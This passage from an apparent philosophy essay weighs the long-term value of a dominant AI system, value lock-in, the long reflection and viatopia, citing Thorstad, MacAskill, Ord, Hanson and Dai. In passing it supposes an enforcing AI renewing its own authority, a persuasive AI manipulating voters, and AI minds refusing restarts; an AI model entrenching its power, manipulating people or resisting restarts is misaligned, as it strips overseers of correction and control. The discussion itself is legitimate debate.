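In a later paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe per century as an example of a pessimistic estimate. If the risk stayed at that level, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, would be worth a tenth of a century. But if the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the same cut would be worth 200 centuries. The second case illustrates the *time of perils hypothesis*, which holds that today's danger is temporary and that humanity will before long be almost free of it. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is the best way to defend the enormous value of preventing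 catastrophe, but he doubts that the hypothesis is true.

He also says that arguments for the hypothesis that don't appeal to AI are too weak to support the conclusion. The possibility of a dominant AI system could provide the missing argument, because such a system might prevent wars, engineered pandemics and dangerous experiments for a very long time. If so, surviving this century could be worth far more than the simple model implies.

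This reply makes the value of survival depend on the stability of an AI-run order, so someone who expects such an order to break down quickly can't rely on the reply. A system that kept civilisation alive might also pursue goals that made survival worth little.

A high risk of disruption doesn't necessarily make the choice between two AI systems unimportant. If a system's fall usually leads to another civilisation rather than extinction, people might have many later chances to improve the future, though those chances would also make the present choice less decisive.

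### Predicting the direction of an effect

Even an effect that lasts a billion years gives nobody a reason to act if people can't tell whether it will be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and wouldn't have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. People choosing an AI system's goals today might be just as unaware of what will matter.

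Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can act reasonably on what they know while leaving room for possibilities they haven't thought of. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that work on AI safety is as likely to make AI more dangerous as safer. If no present action looked good enough, a society could still pay for research into better ones or save its money until an opportunity appeared.

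Doubt about which system is better also reduces expected value much less than a high hazard rate does. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that the system that looks better is better by D per year, and a 49 per cent chance that it is worse by the same amount. The expected gain is then 2 per cent of D ÷ r. At a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹, that still equals 20 million years of D. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ would reduce the gain by a factor of a million.

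This calculation assumes that people can justify a probability of 51 per cent rather than 49. If the evidence supports only a range, such as 40 to 60 per cent, the action looks good at one end and bad at the other, and expected value gives no clear answer. Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible range would undermine their case for AI safety, but they are less sure of this than of their argument about precise probabilities. The objection seems stronger against detailed plans for a constitution meant to last a million years than against preventing a system from torturing its subjects, because almost any moral view condemns torture.

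Tarsney raises a related worry that a civilisation might last for a very long time but move unpredictably between good and bad institutions, so that its survival would have an expected value close to zero. He doubts this because the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. His reply doesn't rule out that the bad ones are more likely, in which case survival would have a large negative expected value.

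### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Someone who always maximised expected value would give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Many people reject this, and could fairly object to choosing pandemic research over thousands of healthy years of life because of an outcome with a probability of 10⁻²⁶. Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that avoids such conclusions without causing other problems.

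Tarsney has proposed a rule that sometimes allows people to ignore small probabilities. The more uncertain people are about the value of everything they can't affect, the smaller a probability has to be before they may ignore it. He thinks this uncertainty is probably large enough that even people who follow the rule should prevent catastrophe when that has the higher expected value, but he describes such cases as borderline.

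Part of the problem comes from considering only one small donation. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and a government that controlled an important AI project might change the odds by several percentage points. Doubts about space settlement and simulated minds remain for larger actors too. But the table for the two AI systems assumed neither, and large actors have strong reasons to care about the choice even at fairly high hazard rates.

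A very low hazard rate isn't necessarily a remote possibility. Finnveden and colleagues put the probability that a trillion-year order is feasible at 20 per cent or more, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that someone will build one. The long-term importance of an AI system's goals would depend on a remote possibility if that chance were one in a trillion, but not if it were a few per cent.

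It also wouldn't follow that most present choices matter mainly for their long-term effects. Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, not more expansive views. A few decisions about who builds a dominant AI system, and what goals it has, could affect the world for millions of years while nearly everything else people do has no lasting effect.

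## Is stability or disruption better for the long-term future?

Whether a dominant AI system's stability is desirable depends on what the system preserves and what would replace it. The system could last for a billion years and be terrible throughout, or it could fall after a century and cause a good society to collapse.

### What would come after a disruption?

Most people would want a good order to last and a bad one to fall. But the founders of a dominant AI system have to decide how hard the system should be to remove, and they can't be certain which kind of order they are building. Their decision should depend partly on what they expect to follow a disruption.

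Suppose a good order is worth 1 per year and extinction is worth 0. The table shows how likely the order must be to turn out good before it is better to make it permanent than to let it fall.

| What follows a disruption | If a bad order is worth −1 per year | If a bad order is worth −3 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery: an open society worth 0.5 per year | Above 75% | Above 87.5% |
| Nothing: extinction | Above 50% | Above 75% |
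| Another order, equally likely to be good or bad | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| A bad order | Any chance at all | Any chance at all |

Founders who expect people to recover and build an open society should make their order permanent only if they are very confident in it. Those who expect a tyranny to take over should prefer permanence even if their own order will probably turn out badly.

The outcome probably also depends on how the order ends. A vote to replace an AI administration would leave its power stations and courts working, while hackers who seized its software would probably install a regime of their own. The order's age matters too, because even an order that was never worth preserving could become dangerous to lose as people come to rely on it. If machines had run every farm and hospital for 10,000 years, a sudden failure might kill most of the people who depended on them.

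### The case against lasting control

Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes anything that would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. If civilisation lasts a million years, a tyranny that falls after a thousand takes up 0.1 per cent of that time, but one that never falls could take up nearly all of it. A permanent dystopia could be worse than extinction if most lives in it were worse than no life at all.

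An order can be a catastrophe in this sense without being cruel. A comfortable society that forbade anyone to leave the Earth or question its founders might still miss almost everything a freer civilisation could have achieved.

Well-meaning founders could cause such a loss because they don't know what later generations would have learned. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill points out that many of the ideal societies people have designed since Plato now look dystopian, and he expects that any designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants. In the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein similarly concludes from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that people shouldn't impose their judgements on later generations, who will probably have more insight.

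A dominant AI system might also remove the causes of moral progress. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because younger scientists with better views replace older ones, not because the older ones change their minds. In his 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, it could stop once people can choose the values of every new AI system and perhaps of their own children. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to any future evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do the same with the moral opinions of their time.

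MacAskill also worries about who would win a contest for total power. He thinks the people likely to become dictators would more often have the *dark tetrad* traits of sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They would therefore be more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. An AI system needn't have these traits, but someone has to set its goals, and a struggle for control of the first such system could favour the same kind of person.

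Even a kind dictator would waste opportunities for compromise between moral views. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy people and another wants to leave the Earth wild. Both could get nearly everything they want if they shared power, but a dictator from either group would have no need to bargain.

### The case for lasting control

The strongest reason to want a powerful and lasting authority is that an open world might destroy itself. *The vulnerable world hypothesis* by Bostrom describes the hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could.

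Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. If 1 in 1,000 major inventions were a black ball, a civilisation that made another 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom's view that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers. He thinks the strength of this reason for wanting them is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The commenter adds that Bostrom also discusses their downsides.

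The hypothesis supports lasting enforcement of a few bans better than it supports a ruler with fixed goals for everything else. An AI system could inspect every laboratory for engineered viruses without having any say over taxes or religion. Ord favours something like this. In a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he guesses that the best protection would be the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He warns that a world with a single point of control could increase existential risk, either through global totalitarianism or by permanently fixing bad values. But it might be hard to keep an AI inspector within its limits, because the power to search every building and stop anyone inside is most of what a government needs to rule.

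Stability could also protect things that people already value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might be worth securing for a very long time, and that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive. Many groups would agree that certain events, such as the use of a weapon that could end civilisation, should never happen.

Some stability may even be necessary to keep the future open. If an open society always runs some risk of becoming a permanent tyranny, it will eventually become one, so it needs a safeguard that lasts as long as the risk does.

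In his Forethought essay, MacAskill notes that failing to entrench one's values can seem reckless when a fascist regime might later take over, but that a fascist could say the same about liberal democracy. The argument therefore gives every group a motive to seize control first, and an impartial observer can't use it to decide which group's values deserve to last.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill calls the resulting problem the *lock-in paradox*. In a passage of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, he says some institutions and ideas need to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He expects that without any rules, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress all the others. His proposed protections include free speech, political experiments, and perhaps international limits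 on how populous one country can become, similar to antitrust laws.

Existing constitutions face the same problem. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles or the protection of human dignity. But founders can also protect the wrong things. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people.

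Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, an institution that resists all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI system might defend elections against coups, fraud and foreign attack, then carry out whatever the voters decide. This would be valuable only if people corrected mistakes more often than they made new ones.

Suppose a society votes on its main laws once a century. Each vote has a 10 per cent chance of replacing bad laws with good ones, and a 1 per cent chance of replacing good laws with bad ones. In the long run, the laws would be good about 91 per cent of the time. If votes were as likely to replace good laws as bad ones, that share would fall to 50 per cent, however rarely the laws changed.

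Now suppose that bad laws also bring a 0.1 per cent chance each century that the government abolishes the vote. On average, it would take about 1.1 million years for the people to become permanently stuck with bad laws. A permanent ban on abolishing the vote would prevent this, so an order meant to stay open to change must keep at least one thing fixed.

The methods that could keep such a rule in force would work equally well for a tyrant, so developing them for a good purpose would also help people with worse purposes. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the middle course might need some of the same procedures as fixing specific values, and would have to leave out any that prevented progress.

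Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. But everyone would then depend on the ruler to be open-minded. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions that prevent empire and keep different cultures alive, and treats technology as if it determined whether values become fixed.

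This is a fair objection to any plan that starts with a single guardian, though MacAskill has also proposed ways to stop one from emerging. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. It also suggests that some agreements to share power after AGI may be possible only if people make them before AI progress speeds up. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will lead has a reason to accept limits it would reject after winning.

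### The long reflection and viatopia

If people don't know which values deserve to last, they could try to find out before doing anything irreversible. This is the idea behind the *long reflection*, which Oxford's Global Priorities Institute defines as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value (cited in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). People might complete it before deciding, for example, whether to settle other stars.

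In Ord's three-stage plan, humanity first makes the risk of existential catastrophe low and keeps it low, then undertakes the long reflection, and finally acts on its conclusions. In 2026, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he had imagined the reflection happening before anyone built superintelligence. He would ideally give it thousands of years, and had calculated that it could last at most millions of years without losing a noticeable share of the future.

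The post he was commenting on, *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), is less optimistic. Dai argues that people aren't safe builders or overseers of powerful AI, and that more time to think might not solve this. He says that people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care too much about status, and are easy to manipulate. But he thinks humanity has somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period, and he hopes this can continue if nobody gains the power to stop it.

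Ord regards self-correction as part of the reflection he has in mind, but he and Dai disagree about the order of the stages. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only after it has mostly corrected itself, because flawed people might settle on the wrong answer or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first. He expects later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That expectation seems reasonable for a bad idea that spreads over centuries, but less so for an AI system that could make such an idea permanent within a few years.

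MacAskill now uses a broader term, *viatopia*, for a society that is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if it isn't ideal itself and nobody yet knows what that future would look like. In *Viatopia*, he compares aiming for such a society to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. A long reflection is one possible version. He tentatively lists conditions that would help with almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. He contrasts this approach with designing a perfect society and with solving only the most urgent problems one at a time.

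MacAskill also suggests reaching viatopia in small steps. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced development for a month, then extend the pause if its leaders decided they needed longer. Or it might invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The representatives could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. This approach is the hopeful counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, since each short period of reflection would help people decide whether to take a longer one.

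A reader of MacAskill's proposal replied that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could gradually produce lock-in. An expiry date would help only if somebody other than the government could enforce it. If the AI system that enforced the constitution also judged whether the world was ready for a new one, it could keep renewing its own authority.

### Could the reflection itself become permanent?

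Hanson thinks this danger is serious enough to make the long reflection a terrible idea. He argues in a 2021 Overcoming Bias post that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. Societies came to be built around the car gradually, for example, and reversing that now would mean rebuilding whole cities. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war.

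Hanson expects that control to change people's values too. After generations in a nearly static world devoted to moral discussion, many people would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt. If 100 groups each had a veto, and each was independently 95 per cent likely to agree to end it, the chance that they would all agree is 0.6 per cent.

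In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues that a long reflection would require authoritarian institutions to keep people from acting in their own interests for so long. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports the objection that measures to reduce existential risk often close off moral options. If so, people can't make the world safe first and leave every important choice for later.

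In his comments on Dai's post, Ord replies that he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, until people can show that the risk is low or unavoidable. He says Hanson is attacking a straw man by treating this as a ban on every new technology until someone proves it safe. Ord's reply answers Hanson's claim that all change would have to stop, but it doesn't fully answer his worry about who would enforce the delay, because a ban on superintelligence or unauthorised space travel would have to be enforced worldwide for as long as the reflection lasted.

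Hanson makes the same point about competition in his 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. He thinks values might eventually converge through competition, but expects this to happen much faster if a central power regulates that competition. He thinks MacAskill's proposals to limit competition and promote deliberation risk creating the dominance MacAskill fears. He suspects that many people favour such controls because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose, though he credits MacAskill with being less certain.

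A reply in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* says the disagreement is really about values, because Hanson doesn't much want to steer the future toward what people care about today. That may explain why he is comfortable with competition. But his warning about central power should also concern people who want to protect present values, since a central power created to protect those values might come to serve different ones.

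Deliberately aiming for lock-in could also backfire, even with good values. Suppose governments delayed AI for a century so that researchers could learn to fix its goals more reliably. The extra research might make lock-in only slightly more likely, while the restrictions could suppress innovation and spread the rot that Hanson sees in old institutions worldwide, leaving a much bleaker future. This is a good argument against accepting long stagnation for the sake of permanence, but a weaker one against a short delay meant to stop a badly designed AI system from becoming permanent.

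### Telling a correction from a disruption

An order that allowed only endorsed changes would need a way to recognise them. The simplest rule, accepting whatever the official procedure produces, could fail. A regime could win every vote honestly by designing its citizens to support it, and a persuasive AI could mislead even citizens who weren't designed this way.

Reflection has the same weakness, because a mistaken change of mind can feel like progress. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines someone trying to find the prime factors of an enormous number. A useful hint reveals a factor they had missed. Then a hypnotist persuades them that the factors are just 2 and 2, and they accept this as another helpful discovery. Arithmetic has a right answer that someone else can check, but other commenters doubt that people have complete "true values" to find.

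The order in which people learn things could also affect what they conclude after reflection. The same commenter notes that someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may interpret Eastern philosophy through Western ideas. An institution might compare groups that were taught differently, as it might compare copies of an AI judge, but this would reveal little if one AI had taught every group.

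Another option is to require each major change to win several votes, perhaps a generation apart. Suppose manipulation succeeds in any one vote 10 per cent of the time, while a real improvement passes 70 per cent of the time. If the votes are independent, requiring three wins in a row cuts manipulation's chance of success to 0.1 per cent, but it also cuts the improvement's chance of passing to 34 per cent. Any procedure that is harder to manipulate will probably also reject more good ideas.

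The commenter also suggests using the values of 2026 as a check. If almost everyone later adopted values that people in 2026 would hate, a destructive ideology might have taken over society. He admits that if earlier civilisations had used the same check, they might have permanently required wives to obey their husbands. It would therefore be better to respond to such a conflict in values with a longer debate than with a veto.

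Changes that would prevent any later correction are easier to judge. Suppose a majority votes to end elections and give an AI system permanent control. This change is legitimate by the founders' standards if they endorsed every result of a vote, but it defeats the purpose if they endorsed voting because it lets people fix mistakes. The founders would have to settle in advance which of these they meant, because an AI system that enforced the result could make it irreversible.

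### The minds that would keep it stable

The AI systems that maintain the order might have interests of their own. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequently restarting AI minds, and some ways of testing them, would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. If AI systems can be harmed, an institution that relied on these methods might be a moral catastrophe.

They illustrate how thorough such tests could be with the example of discovering the motives of a digital copy of a person. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with separate copies. They could place some in very stressful situations, give them drugs or alter their simulated brain chemistry. Other copies might spend years in invented surroundings. Testers might also directly edit an AI system's beliefs so that it was sure nobody was testing it.

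An institution that restarted a million AI judges every day for a million years would carry out about 365 trillion restarts. The harm could outweigh any benefit of the order if each restart were like killing a person, but there might be nothing wrong with restarting the judges if it were like waking someone from a dreamless sleep.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that what harms an AI could be very different from what harms a person, and that people might be able to design minds that these methods don't harm. They also note that the methods are worth studying because unscrupulous people could use them anyway. Designing such minds looks like the best solution, but it would be hard to confirm that the methods didn't harm them. If developers trained an AI system to accept restarts, its lack of complaint wouldn't be good evidence that restarts did it no harm.

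The founders could instead give AI minds a right to refuse restarts and tests. But each mind that refused would stay in place with a longer history and more chances to drift, so treating the minds humanely might make the order less stable.
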